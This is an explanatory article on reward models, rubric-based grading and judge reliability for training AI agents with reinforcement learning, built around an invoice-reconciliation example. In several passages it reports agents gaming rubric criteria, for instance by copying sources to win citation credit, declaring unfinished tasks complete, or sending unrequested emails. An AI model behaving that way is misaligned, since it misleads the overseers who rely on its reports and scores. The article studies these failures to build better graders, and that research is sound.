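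Labels from stronger models are much cheaper, and both Agent-RRM and the judges in Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment were trained on labels from gpt-oss-120b. A judge trained this way inherits the stronger model's biases and misses the same errors. If gpt-oss-120b overrates agents that say they have double-checked their figures, Agent-RRM will learn to overrate them too, and comparing the two models' judgments won't reveal the problem because they will agree.

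Exact checks on related tasks avoid both problems. *Reward Reasoning Model* used about 420,000 pairs, of which 180,000 came from questions with known answers. Small models answered each question several times, a program checked the answers, and each pair combined a correct answer with an incorrect one. GPT-4o labeled another 80,000 pairs, and the rest came from existing collections. Labels from exact checks are rarely wrong, but they cover only tasks that can be checked exactly, so a judge trained on them may get a lot of practice at finding algebra errors without ever having to decide whether a memo should open with the largest discrepancy. A lucky guess can also be labeled correct, since the program checks only the final answer.

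It's unclear how much the exact checks mattered in that case. The 7-billion-parameter version of the judge was trained without those 180,000 pairs, yet it picked correct mathematics answers 82% of the time, compared with 56% for Skywork-Reward. Much of its skill probably came from its base model's reasoning ability. The survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues similarly reports that models that are better at solving mathematics and coding problems also tend to be better at judging them.

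### Attempts from an unfamiliar agent

A grader learns whatever separates good attempts from bad ones in its training data. Suppose all the example attempts at the invoice job came from one weak agent, which usually failed because it stopped before reading the whole inbox. Reading every email would then be an excellent sign of a good attempt, so the grader would learn to reward it. A stronger agent always reads every email but fails in other ways, such as matching a credit note to the wrong invoice, and the training data contains few examples of those failures.

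The survey found that many reward models, especially those that output only a score, become less reliable when the subject, difficulty or reasoning format changes. Its evidence comes from reasoning problems, but agents also differ in which tools they call and in what order, so a reward model can encounter more kinds of unfamiliar input when grading them.

The usual precaution is to train the grader on output from a variety of models. Fan and colleagues collected trajectories from eight models, ranging from 7 billion parameters to the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1, to cover as many kinds of error as possible. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained their judges only on answers from a pool of other models, and excluded a model closely related to one of their policies. Even varied initial data can't cover everything, because the agent changes during training, so developers may have to retrain the grader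 along the way.

### When a prompted model is enough

Some developers prompt a general language model to grade attempts instead of training a reward model. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) does this for agents that carry out tasks in a simulated company. Each task has a list of narrow factual criteria. The language model judges whether the attempt meets each one, and the reward is the fraction met. The model can do this without being trained as a grader because each criterion is a specific claim about the state of the environment.

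A powerful general model can also be a better grader than smaller specialist models on broader questions. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained two models of about 8 billion parameters with different graders on a mixture of mathematics, code, translation and chat. The tasks required single answers, not agent work. The Llama-based model averaged 37.8 across the benchmarks before training. Its average rose to 39.9 with a prompted GPT-5 as the grader, but fell to between 17.3 and 34.1 with each of four published reward models. The Qwen-based model rose from 29.1 to 45.9 with GPT-5 and to between 29.3 and 39.1 with the published reward models.

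The comparison is somewhat biased toward GPT-5, because GPT-5 also scored the chat answers and part of the translation results in the final evaluation. GPT-5 was also expensive to use. A run of only 80 training steps took about 120 million input and output tokens.

Training a judge makes more sense when the developer's standard differs from the general model's, or when the general model costs too much to run on every attempt. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuning brought small judges much closer to gpt-oss-120b's verdicts than prompting alone did. A prompt may be enough if the finance lead can write down what she wants. If she can only point to memos she likes, the developer can use those memos as training data. A small trial of the grader before training, which NVIDIA recommends, is an inexpensive way to find out whether a prompt is enough.

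### Ranking several attempts together

A judge that scores attempts one at a time can be inconsistent. It might give the same memo 0.6 on one reading and 0.7 on the next, and GRPO would treat that as a real difference. *RULER*, a grading tool from the agent-training software company OpenPipe, shows the judge a whole group of attempts at once. The judge scores each from 0 to 1, and these scores are used as the rewards. The method needs a clear description of the task but no labels.

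A judge that provides scores for GRPO has to get the distances between scores roughly right, as well as the ranking. OpenPipe argues that ranking is easier than absolute scoring, but its further claim that GRPO needs only the ranking isn't quite right. In OpenPipe's example, a judge gives three jokes scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which produce advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22. If the middle score is changed to 0.8, the ranking stays the same but the advantages become +0.84, +0.56 and −1.40, so GRPO now reinforces the middle joke.

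Ranking also doesn't show when every attempt was bad. If the explanations in all four memos are invented, the memo with the most plausible one still ranks first. Long trajectories are a practical problem too, because the judge has to read the whole group at once. Four attempts of 64,000 tokens each would come to as many as 256,000 tokens, although RULER reduces this somewhat by removing openings that the attempts share. OpenPipe recommends groups of four to eight attempts, because larger groups can confuse the judge.

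OpenPipe's launch announcement, *Show HN*, reports results on four production tasks. Small models trained with RULER beat the best prompted frontier model on all four, and they beat models trained with hand-written reward functions on three. RULER's documentation describes the margin over hand-written reward functions as slight. OpenPipe was testing its own product, and independent tests are hard to find.

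*Reward Reasoning Model* offers independent support for the broader idea that a model can be trained on relative verdicts. In its experiment with written answers, a model answered each question eight times, and the judge compared each answer with four others chosen at random, picking the better one each time. The Elo system, which rates chess players from their wins and losses, turned these results into rewards. The model's scores on two benchmarks of science and general knowledge improved steadily, even though the training did not use the correct answers. Comparing two answers at a time avoids long inputs but needs many more calls to the judge, with 32 comparisons per question in this experiment.

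### Choosing a grader for each task

Since different graders are good at different things, a developer can also let a language model choose between them. RLAR, a system from a paper by Feng, Wang and colleagues, starts with one general reward model in its library. For each training question, GPT-5 decides whether the library already has a suitable grader. If not, GPT-5 either writes a checking program or searches Hugging Face, a public repository of models, for a small reward model that fits the task. RLAR adds the new grader to the library after some basic tests.

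Models trained with RLAR averaged 41.7 (Llama) and 47.2 (Qwen), slightly better than with GPT-5 as the judge, and RLAR used about a fifth as many GPT-5 tokens. Removing its ability to write checking programs hurt results in mathematics and code, while removing its search for reward models hurt results in chat and translation. Choosing graders at random made almost all results worse.

A separate test measured how well GPT-5.1 chooses reward models, using 400 comparisons from RewardBench 2, a later version of the benchmark. GPT-5.1 chose one of fifty models for each comparison and got 90.4% right, while the best single model got 87.2%. A perfect chooser would have reached 93.5%, because none of the fifty models gave the right verdict on the rest. RLAR relies on the published descriptions of reward models. Feng, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these can be out of date and that someone could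 write a misleading one to get a model selected.

RewardAgent, an earlier system by Peng and colleagues (2025), uses a language model to combine graders that its developers specified in advance. These graders cover both human preferences and correctness. This approach is less flexible than finding or writing new graders, but it may suit the invoice job better. Each attempt at that job needs both a program to check the totals and a judge to grade the explanations, and RLAR picks only one grader for each question.

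## How does a rubric turn a vague goal into a reward?

The finance lead can't write a rule that separates good memos from bad ones, but she can probably name some things a good memo does and some things the agent must not do. A rubric lists these as weighted criteria. A judge marks each criterion, and a formula combines the marks into one number.

### Combining the marks

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained an agent to search the web and write long reports with citations. They scored each report with this formula:

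reward = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of the positive weights

The judge gives each criterion a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1. A criterion that describes a fault has a negative weight, so a mark of 1 there lowers the agent's score.

Suppose that in one attempt at the invoice job, the agent explains the $300 difference correctly and puts it first, but reports only one of two missing credit notes. It also emails a supplier to demand a refund.

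| Criterion | Weight | Mark | Weight × mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the $300 difference correctly | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Reports both missing credit notes | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Opens with the largest discrepancy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sends an email that nobody requested | −2 | 1 | −2 |

The last column adds up to 3 and the positive weights add up to 6, so the reward is 3/6 = 0.5. Without the email, the reward would be 5/6, or about 0.83.

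The denominator includes only positive weights, so a perfect attempt earns exactly 1. An attempt that achieves nothing and sends the email earns −2/6, or about −0.33. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, uses the same scoring, and one search agent in Shao and colleagues' comparison scored −13% on it.

Some developers rephrase each fault as something to avoid, such as "sends no unrequested email", and give it a positive weight. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rescored HealthBench answers this way, and the scores rose throughout because the model now got credit for avoiding faults, which it mostly did anyway. The invoice attempt would rise from 0.5 to 5/8, and the same attempt without the email from 0.83 to 7/8. This makes no difference to GRPO when the rubric is the only reward. Each new reward is the old one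 multiplied by 6, plus 2, all divided by 8, and GRPO cancels out both the added constant and the change of scale. The choice matters when developers add other rewards of a fixed size, as Shao and colleagues did for correct formatting, searching and good citations.

### What a weighted sum can hide

Suppose another attempt explains the $300 difference, misses both credit notes, leaves the difference until the end of the memo and emails nobody. It also earns 3/6 = 0.5. The finance lead probably wouldn't consider the two attempts equal, because she can send back an incomplete memo but can't take back a demand for money. An attempt with a perfect memo and the email earns 4/6, or 0.67, so GRPO would favor it over the attempt that emailed nobody. A weight of −2 therefore lets the agent make up for sending the email by doing well on other criteria.

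A developer can forbid the email by setting the reward to zero whenever the judge reports one. But then a good attempt earns nothing if the judge is mistaken.

Less obviously, overlapping criteria can penalize the same mistake twice. If one criterion requires the correct explanation of the $300 difference and another requires the memo to match every email to the right invoice, one wrong match can fail both and lower the reward by more than either criterion's weight.

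The reward also depends on whether the rubric allows partial marks. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that write research reports, gives the example of a report on whether social media has done more good than harm. The rubric awards 5 points for covering at least five areas of society and 3 for discussing regulation, and it deducts 4 for sweeping claims without citations. The report covers enough areas, omits regulation and partly commits this fault. If half marks are allowed, it loses 2 points for the fault and scores 3, which is divided by the 8 positive points available to give a reward of 0.375. If the judge can only mark yes or no, it doesn't count the fault, so the report scores 5 and the reward is 0.625.

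### Evidence from single answers

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether rubrics make better rewards than a judge's general impression. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, to write single answers to medical and science questions without tools. There were about 20,000 training questions in each field. For every question, a stronger model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric, with criteria such as applying the right formula or recommending a safe dose. Each criterion was labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. GPT-4o-mini graded 16 answers to each question.

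Gunjal and colleagues turned the rubrics into rewards in two ways. One was a weighted sum, with weights of 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. They compared both methods with a judge that rated answers without a rubric, a judge that also saw the reference answer, and a fixed list of general criteria for all questions.

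In their July 2025 abstract, Gunjal and colleagues reported a relative gain of up to 28% over simple ratings on a 1,000-question part of HealthBench. In a later version of the paper, they reported gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so a model trained on rubrics has practiced for that kind of test. GPQA-Diamond doesn't have this problem, but the gain there is much smaller.

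Relative gains are also hard to interpret without the scores behind them. In one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench questions, tested on another 1,000, and used the single-rating method for all the rubrics:

| Basis of the judge's rating | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| General impression | 23.9% |
| Comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric from a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
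| Rubric from physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric from a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Compared with scoring by general impressions, the best rubric added 12 points, while a reference answer without any rubric added 7.8. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method significantly beats the reference answer, but the difference in this table is only 0.3 points. Rubrics seem to help, though much of the benefit comes from telling the judge what a correct answer contains.

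Across the main experiments, the single rating did better than the weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues describe the weighted sum as more brittle but easier to interpret. For example, a developer can look up exactly why an attempt scored 0.5. A judge that gives a single rating can let the refund email outweigh a good memo, but it may weigh them differently next time.

Weighting the criteria by importance made little difference. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels, the HealthBench score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%. Removing the pitfall criteria left the score unchanged, perhaps because the model that wrote them was bad at predicting which mistakes the trained model would make. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. The fixed list of general criteria also did poorly, because it contained nothing specific to any question.

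### Rubrics that change during training

Shao and colleagues applied the same idea to an agent, DR Tulu. They started with Qwen3-8B and gave it tools to search the web, open pages and search scientific papers. They first trained it to imitate about 16,000 example attempts, many of them by GPT-5, then used reinforcement learning on about 9,000 questions that called for long answers.

A fixed rubric for a research question has two weaknesses. Whoever writes it may not know the facts that a good report would uncover, and the agent may develop faults that nobody expected. Shao and colleagues therefore let the rubric change during training:

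1. Before training, they search the web for each question and give the results to a language model, GPT-4.1, which writes the initial criteria. These remain in use throughout.
2. During training, the agent makes several attempts at a question. GPT-4.1 reads them side by side, along with what the agent found in its searches and the current criteria. It then proposes up to five new criteria. Positive ones reward strengths or new information that the rubric doesn't yet cover, and negative ones penalize faults in the attempts.
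3. GPT-4.1-mini marks the final reports on all the criteria, and GRPO updates the agent.
4. The system deletes any added criterion on which every attempt got the same mark. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their marks and keeps only the highest, up to a fixed number.

If every memo opens with the largest discrepancy, the criterion that checks for this adds the same amount to every reward, so deleting it doesn't change the differences between rewards. But if the agent later stops putting the largest discrepancy first, the reward won't penalize the change until GPT-4.1 detects it and adds the criterion again.

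Another drawback of ranking by standard deviation is that a criterion ranks highest when about half the attempts meet it, whether or not it is important. A vague criterion that the judge marks almost at random can also have a high standard deviation, so the system may keep it for the wrong reason.

In a small demonstration, Shao and colleagues trained a model without tools on a single request to write a survey of retrieval-augmented generation. The only initial criterion was that the survey should mention the first paper on the technique. Some attempts unexpectedly contained Python code, which the fixed criterion did not penalize. When the rubric could change, GPT-4.1 added criteria that penalized irrelevant code, and the code became less common.

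New criteria can also counter an agent's attempts to game the existing ones. For example, an agent can score well on citations by copying passages word for word from the sources, and a negative criterion can penalize that.

### Facts in the criteria

A judge can check "mentions benchmarks A and B" by looking for the two names. "Discusses relevant benchmarks" is easier to write, but a report can meet it with a superficial sentence or an invented benchmark. Shao and colleagues counted how many criteria made a specific factual claim and how often those claims were correct:

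| Source of the criteria | Share with a factual claim | Accuracy of the claims |
|---|---|---|
| One general rubric for every question | 0% | — |
| A model's own knowledge | 22% | 0.94 |
| Initial web search | 56% | 0.97 |
| Comparison of attempts during training | 52% | 1.00 |

A language model with a search tool checked the claims. Those it could neither confirm nor refute didn't lower the accuracy, so the 1.00 means that the model found no errors, not that it confirmed every claim.

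Searching helped more than these small differences in accuracy suggest, because it more than doubled the share of criteria with something definite to check. When an accountant writes the criterion "the $300 difference is a correction dated 14 March", the judge can check whether the memo gives that explanation without having to work it out itself. But a criterion with a wrong fact penalizes correct memos.

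### How much DR Tulu gained

Reinforcement learning improved DR Tulu on all four of the main benchmarks, which test long answers about science, medicine and general topics. The gains over the fine-tuned model ranged from 6.4 to 16.0 points:

| Agent | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu, fine-tuned only | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 |
| DR Tulu, after reinforcement learning | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 |
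| Tongyi DeepResearch | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 |

An agent that is good at finding one fact doesn't necessarily write good reports. Tongyi DeepResearch is the strongest of several open models trained mainly on questions with short, checkable answers. It averages 50.0, while DR Tulu averages 65.6 despite having 8 billion parameters to Tongyi's 30 billion. Smaller models also trained mainly on such questions scored much lower, with 14.9 for Search-R1 and 10.3 for ASearcher.

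Part of the gap, however, exists simply because the other open models don't produce citations, so they get nothing for citation quality on ScholarQA. Without that benchmark, DR Tulu's lead over Tongyi shrinks from 15.6 points to 6.8. DR Tulu also beats OpenAI's agent by an average of 0.7 points across all four benchmarks, but trails it by 2 points when ScholarQA is excluded. OpenAI's agent was so expensive to test that two of its scores come from samples of only 100 questions.

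Only part of DR Tulu's ability comes from rubrics. Qwen3-8B with the same search tools averaged 31.9 before any training, and imitation raised this to about 54. Reinforcement learning then added 11.7 points. To check that the rubrics mattered, Shao and colleagues also trained the agent on random rewards, and it performed worse than when trained on rubrics.

They also compared different fixed rubrics in shorter runs of 500 training steps. The average score started at 54.7 and reached 54.8 with one general rubric, 55.6 with criteria based on a model's own knowledge and 56.7 with criteria based on a search. Almost all of this improvement was on ScholarQA. Even with the search-based criteria, scores on HealthBench and DeepResearchBench were nearly unchanged, and ResearchQA fell by 1.7 points. Some benchmarks that looked flat at first improved with longer training. Changing the rubric during training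 raised scores by up to 2 points over the fixed search-based criteria, and the gap grew as training went on.

All four benchmarks grade long answers with rubrics, so they favor models trained with rubrics. Questions with short known answers give a less biased check. On three sets of such questions, DR Tulu's average accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3% during reinforcement learning, although that stage used only long answers.

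Shao and colleagues found that the models with the highest rubric scores in training weren't necessarily the best on the benchmarks, possibly because they had adapted to one judge's preferences.

### Rubrics for tool use

DR Tulu's judge receives only the final report, which is enough for a research question but not for the invoice job. *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO* (Dumitru, Rane and colleagues, 2026) gives its judge the agent's tool calls as well. The article comes from Scale AI, which sells training data.

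The agent, Qwen2.5-14B, learned from 3,000 tasks involving calendars, email, customer records and other tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the fraction of essential criteria met. Dumitru and colleagues tested the agent on MCP Atlas, a benchmark of tasks that require many tool calls:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of criteria that the agent addressed | 23.5% | 30.4% |
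| Pass rate with a threshold of 0.50 | 15.8% | 31.9% |
| Pass rate with a threshold of 0.75 | 7.7% | 17.3% |

The pass rates roughly doubled, but the trained agent still failed about two thirds of the tasks even at the lower threshold. It also made fewer failed or repeated tool calls and more often finished the task on its own, whereas the untrained model had frequently run out of steps.

One of their sample attempts shows how a rubric can reward part of a failed attempt. A user asked for figures on billing support tickets and customer feedback, and for the last login of whoever wrote the first comment on the earliest-resolved billing ticket. The agent retrieved the billing tickets but looked up the comment and login for the wrong one. For the feedback, it searched a stock-market tool, matched a name to an unrelated company and downloaded that company's share prices. It then reported that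 billing tickets had fallen by 100%, even though there had been 15 in November. An exact check on the full answer would give this attempt no reward, but a rubric can still give it credit for a correct step, such as retrieving the billing tickets.

Dumitru and colleagues argue that this partial credit was essential because more than 85% of attempts didn't fully solve their task and would have earned zero from a pass-or-fail reward. This slightly overstates the problem, since a failed attempt still teaches the agent something when another attempt in its group succeeds. The argument holds only for tasks where every attempt fails.

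The experiment compares the trained agent only with the untrained one, so it can't separate the effect of the rubrics from the effect of practicing on 3,000 suitable tasks. A different reward might have worked as well. Scale also has a commercial reason to credit the data, and the article ends with an invitation to ask about the dataset.

### Who writes the criteria

Experts are the obvious people to write rubrics, but their time is expensive. For *ResearchRubrics*, one person wrote each task and its criteria, a second reviewed and revised them with the first, and a third made final changes. The contributors had strong technical backgrounds and worked on familiar topics, but they were not specialists in every subject. The benchmark's 101 tasks and 2,593 criteria took more than 2,800 hours, or nearly 28 hours per task.

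A rubric works for every attempt at its task, so even one that takes 28 hours to produce saves human time after about 110 attempts, compared with spending 15 minutes grading each invoice attempt by hand. But training needs many different tasks. At 28 hours each, rubrics for DR Tulu's 9,000 questions would take about 250,000 hours, or 125 person-years. A less careful process would take less time, but probably still too much for most developers.

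Models therefore write most of the rubrics for training. Sharma and colleagues chose not to use models even for first drafts, because a reviewer who starts from a model's list may miss what it leaves out. But in the HealthBench experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, a model with a reference answer wrote slightly more useful rubrics than the physicians did. Without a reference answer, model-written rubrics led to scores between 31.1% and 34.2%. GPT-4o's rubrics did best, but those from a model with 7 billion parameters did slightly better than those from one with 32 billion. Knowledge of the task seems to matter more than model size for writing a useful rubric.

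A model can even write its own criteria. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) had a model propose criteria for good reasoning, then rewarded its reasoning only for meeting them, without checking the final answers. The model's reasoning improved steadily. With random rewards, it didn't improve, and its performance dropped suddenly after about 200 steps. The paper tested written reasoning rather than tool use, though, and a model may judge good reasoning more reliably than it can guess what a particular finance lead wants.

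### When the agent's own model is the judge

The judge can also be the same model as the agent. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, did this with Kimi K2, an open-weight model from July 2025. For open-ended requests, Kimi K2 compares pairs of its own answers using a set of rubrics, and the comparisons provide the reward. A model that judges itself could gradually become more lenient or start rewarding odd qualities. To prevent this, Moonshot also keeps training the judge on attempts at tasks that a program can check exactly, so it is possible to tell which of the judge's verdicts were right.

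This relies on good judgment carrying over from one kind of task to another. Practice on mathematics might well make a judge better at noticing that a memo's figures don't add up, but it's less clear why it would help the judge decide how much detail the finance lead wants. With Kimi K2.5, in 2026, Moonshot extended model-based grading beyond conversation to agents that write code, search the web or produce documents. It also used several alternative rubrics, so that the model being trained would be less likely to exploit the quirks of a single one.

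Without that kind of calibration, self-judging can fail badly. *RLVP* (2026) used the agent's own model to find violations of rules about how an agent should work. The judge detected obvious surface violations but almost never detected others, such as overwriting a file without reading it first, even when given the rules. On tasks where every attempt failed, a program that checked the rules was an effective reward, while the agent learned nothing from the model's own judgments. In that test the judge caught every real violation, but it also reported violations in about 6% of the cases that had none. Freezing the judge during training didn't fix this weakness.

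A similar arrangement worked better in DR Tulu. In one run, Shao and colleagues replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model the agent had started from. After 1,000 steps, the average score had risen from about 54 to 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models. The tasks were quite different from those in *RLVP*. The model that wrote the criteria could compare several reports on the same question and didn't need to spot a rare mistake in a long record of actions.

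### Do judges and experts agree?

*Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe's overview of the field, lists several known biases of language-model judges. They tend to favor long answers and their own answers, and they have trouble grading answers to questions they couldn't solve. A specific criterion reduces all of these problems, especially the last, because it can include the fact that the judge would otherwise have to find.

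Gunjal and colleagues tested whether rubrics make judge models more accurate, using about 3,000 HealthBench questions. Each question had an answer that medical practitioners had approved and an altered, worse version of it, and the judge had to score the approved answer higher. Rubrics improved accuracy for judges of every size tested, most of all for the smallest. They also helped when a 7-billion-parameter judge was used in training, where the trained model scored 4.7 points higher if the judge had rubrics than if it didn't.

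The test probably makes judges look better than they would in practice, because telling a good answer from a deliberately damaged copy is easier than ranking four invoice memos that are all partly right. It also measures agreement on which answer is better overall. An expert and a judge might agree on every mark and still disagree about the total, because the expert would never let a well-organized memo make up for an unrequested demand for money.

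Rubrics also tend to reward what an answer includes. In one set that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* examined, about 90% of the criteria required something to be present and fewer than 9% required something to be absent. HealthBench was more balanced, at 76% and 23%. A memo that adds a paragraph for every possible discrepancy can therefore earn marks that the finance lead, who wanted a short memo, wouldn't have given. A better judge doesn't solve this, because when the score is a weighted sum of the criteria, no judge can deduct points for a fault that the rubric leaves out, and agents can learn to exploit such gaps.

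## How can a reward model tell what the agent actually did?

A rubric can include the criterion "sends no unrequested email", but a judge can only check it with a record of the emails the agent sent. Written answers don't raise this problem, because the judge sees all of the work. An agent leaves part of its work in the environment, as edited cells and sent messages, and its final message is only its own account of what it did, which may be wrong. The full record is more reliable, but it can run to tens of thousands of words.

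### Four kinds of evidence

A grader can use the agent's final message, the full trajectory, the state of the environment after the attempt, or facts that it finds by acting in the environment itself (probing). Each of these leaves something out in the invoice job:

| Evidence | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Final message | How clear the memo is and what it puts first | An invented discount, an overwritten figure, the demand for a refund |
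| Full trajectory | Which emails the agent opened, and what it edited and sent | A credit note in an email that the agent never opened |
| Final state | The spreadsheet and the sent mail as the agent left them | Whether the agent read the supplier's explanation or guessed it |
| Probing | Anything in the inbox or spreadsheet that the grader looks up | Anything it doesn't look up |

The final state contains every email, including the missed credit note, but a fixed program will find the note only if its developer wrote a check for it. A grader that probes can search for credit notes after reading the memo, without a prewritten check. Both kinds of grader have to compare the spreadsheet with the starting copy to detect an overwritten figure.

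The trajectory can also mislead the judge in the same way it misled the agent. In an example from *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), a user asks how many documents in an archive date from 1920. The search tool replies that it found 20, omitting information that a clearer reply would include. A model that checked the agent's answer against this reply wrongly judged the answer to be supported. When the tools gave clearer replies, the checking models reversed their verdicts in most cases. Similarly, if an inbox search returns only the first 50 matches without saying so, the agent and the judge may both conclude that no credit note exists.

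A judge given the right evidence may still not use it. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) tests this with evidence files from agents that manage computer networks. Each of 24 files had one visible defect planted in it, such as an outdated snapshot or an observation that a later one contradicted. Two language-model judges accepted all 24. A simple program rejected them all, but it had the advantage of being written to catch those kinds of defect. The test was also small, since the 24 files were made from only six originals.

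### How often judges agree with people

*CUARewardBench* (2025) measures how well models judge computer-use agents. It contains 272 attempts by seven agents at desktop tasks, all with fewer than 25 steps. People labeled 139 of the attempts as successes and 133 as failures. An attempt that did what the user asked still counted as a failure if it left unwanted changes that someone would have to repair.

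The judges were open models that can read screenshots. The best one, GLM-4.5V, agreed with the human label on 82.0% of attempts with one prompt and 80.1% with a stricter one. Median agreement across all model and prompt combinations was about 71%, and a judge that accepted every attempt would have scored 51%.

Missing evidence caused few of the best judge's mistakes. Of 53 that were analyzed, 19 were errors of reasoning and 16 were misreadings of a screenshot. In one case, the agent had to strike through a line of text but missed the last few characters, and the judge didn't notice. Only one mistake came from something the screenshots couldn't show, which was the file size of an image that the agent had to compress to under 600 KB. Hidden facts probably matter more in the invoice job, because an unopened email never appears on the screen.

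Combining judges made their verdicts more reliable but left many attempts without one. *CUARewardBench* tried accepting a verdict only when three judges, made from two models and two prompts, all agreed. Based on the published rates, they agreed on about 178 of the 272 attempts and were right on about 163 of those, or 92%. A developer could generate more attempts to replace the discarded ones, but *CUARewardBench* notes that those might have been especially useful for learning. It did not test the method in reinforcement learning.

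*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) built a larger test with longer attempts. It collected 1,019 attempts of up to 100 steps on websites, Android phones, and Windows and Ubuntu computers. Three people labeled each attempt after looking at every screenshot and action, and two senior reviewers resolved disagreements. Labeling took most of the roughly 800 hours of human work that went into the benchmark. A correct answer still counted as a failure if the agent had not obtained or confirmed it through the environment, so an agent could not succeed by guessing.

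In *OSReward*, Sun and colleagues tested 27 judges, giving each the agent's written reasoning and actions and the last five screenshots. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate at 89.7%, and the median judge scored 84.5%. These figures are higher than those in *CUARewardBench*, but the results aren't directly comparable because *OSReward* has different tasks and includes stronger, more expensive judges.

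### The cases that also divide people

*OSReward* includes a subset of 284 hard attempts, mostly ones the human annotators disagreed on. Claude Opus 4.8, the best judge, got 69.7% of these right, and the average judge got 52%. Failures make up 70% of the hard attempts, so a program that rejected everything would be as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, but it would be useless as a reward because every attempt would get the same score. Claude Opus 4.8 does distinguish good attempts from bad ones, since it accepts about 70% of the hard successes and rejects about 70% of the hard failures.

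Most judges are much too lenient. Across all the attempts, they accepted failures three times as often as they rejected successes. The typical mistake was to accept an unfinished task, often one that the agent had declared complete. One open model, Qwen3-VL-30B, caught only 1.5% of the hard failures.

Sun and colleagues blame the judges' reliance on the agent's own account. When they removed the agent's reasoning and actions from the input, accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 points and 22.7% of verdicts changed. Using a different selection of screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a point. But removing only the reasoning lowered accuracy by just 1.8 points, so the judges get much of their information from the record of what the agent did rather than from what it claimed. The experiment shows that judges depend on the text, but it's less clear how often confident claims mislead them.

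Judges were even worse at rating how good a successful attempt was. Sun and colleagues had people rate how well the agent's actions matched the user's intent, using two levels for successful attempts. The best judge, GPT-5.5, averaged 58.7% correct across the two levels, where guessing would get 50%. The invoice job depends on this kind of judgment whenever several attempts produce an acceptable memo.

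### The price of a reliable judge

A reward model has to give far more verdicts than a benchmark needs. Sun and colleagues estimated the cost for a modest training run with 200 updates, 16 tasks per update and 16 attempts per task, which comes to 51,200 verdicts. They also trained their own judges, called OS-Shepherd, to see whether a small model could do the work:

| Judge | Accuracy, all attempts | Accuracy, hard attempts | Hard failures caught | Cost of 51,200 verdicts |
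|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 69.7% | 69.7% | about $4,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 67.3% | 67.7% | about $2,300 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.1% | 60.2% | 57.6% | about $68 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 76.7% | 39.4% | 14.1% | not reported |

OS-Shepherd-9B costs roughly 30 to 60 times less than the two large judges. It scores within four points of them across all attempts, but seven to ten points below them on the hard ones. A version with 35 billion parameters did only slightly better on the hard attempts and no better overall.

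Sun and colleagues had several strong judges grade a large collection of attempts, then kept the roughly 85% on which nearly all the judges agreed. They trained OS-Shepherd, a small judge, to imitate the written reasoning behind these verdicts, then used reinforcement learning to give it extra practice on failed attempts that looked like successes. OS-Shepherd can still inherit mistakes that the strong judges share, and Sun and colleagues found that strong judges tend to be wrong about the same attempts.

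Reinforcement learning was used only to train the judge, OS-Shepherd, not an agent. The judge's accuracy makes it a plausible source of rewards, but how much an agent would learn from it is still unknown.

### Graders that investigate

A grader with tools can check the agent's claims for itself. VAGEN, a system from Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, does this for agents that operate software through its screens. It works in three stages and stops as soon as it has enough evidence:

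1. It reads the task, the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions.
2. If those don't settle the matter, it opens screenshots from earlier steps.
3. If it still can't decide, it runs commands or operates the software itself.

As Leike and colleagues assumed, checking is often easier than doing. To check the purchase of a book, for instance, VAGEN only needs to open the order page. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55.9% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop work, but as VAGEN's underlying model it agreed with the benchmark's test scripts on 83.1% of the attempts. Those scripts sometimes reject correct work, so people also labeled the attempts. The table below gives each grader's agreement with the human labels, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 behind every grader:

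| Grader and its evidence | Stronger agent | Weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
| DigiRL: final screenshot | 73.8% | 79.8% |
| ZeroGUI: last 15 screenshots | 83.7% | 86.7% |
| FullTrajEval: last 15 screenshots, plus the agent's text and actions | 84.7% | 85.3% |
| ProRe: mainly probing | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| VAGEN: trajectory first, then probing | 92.9% | 93.4% |

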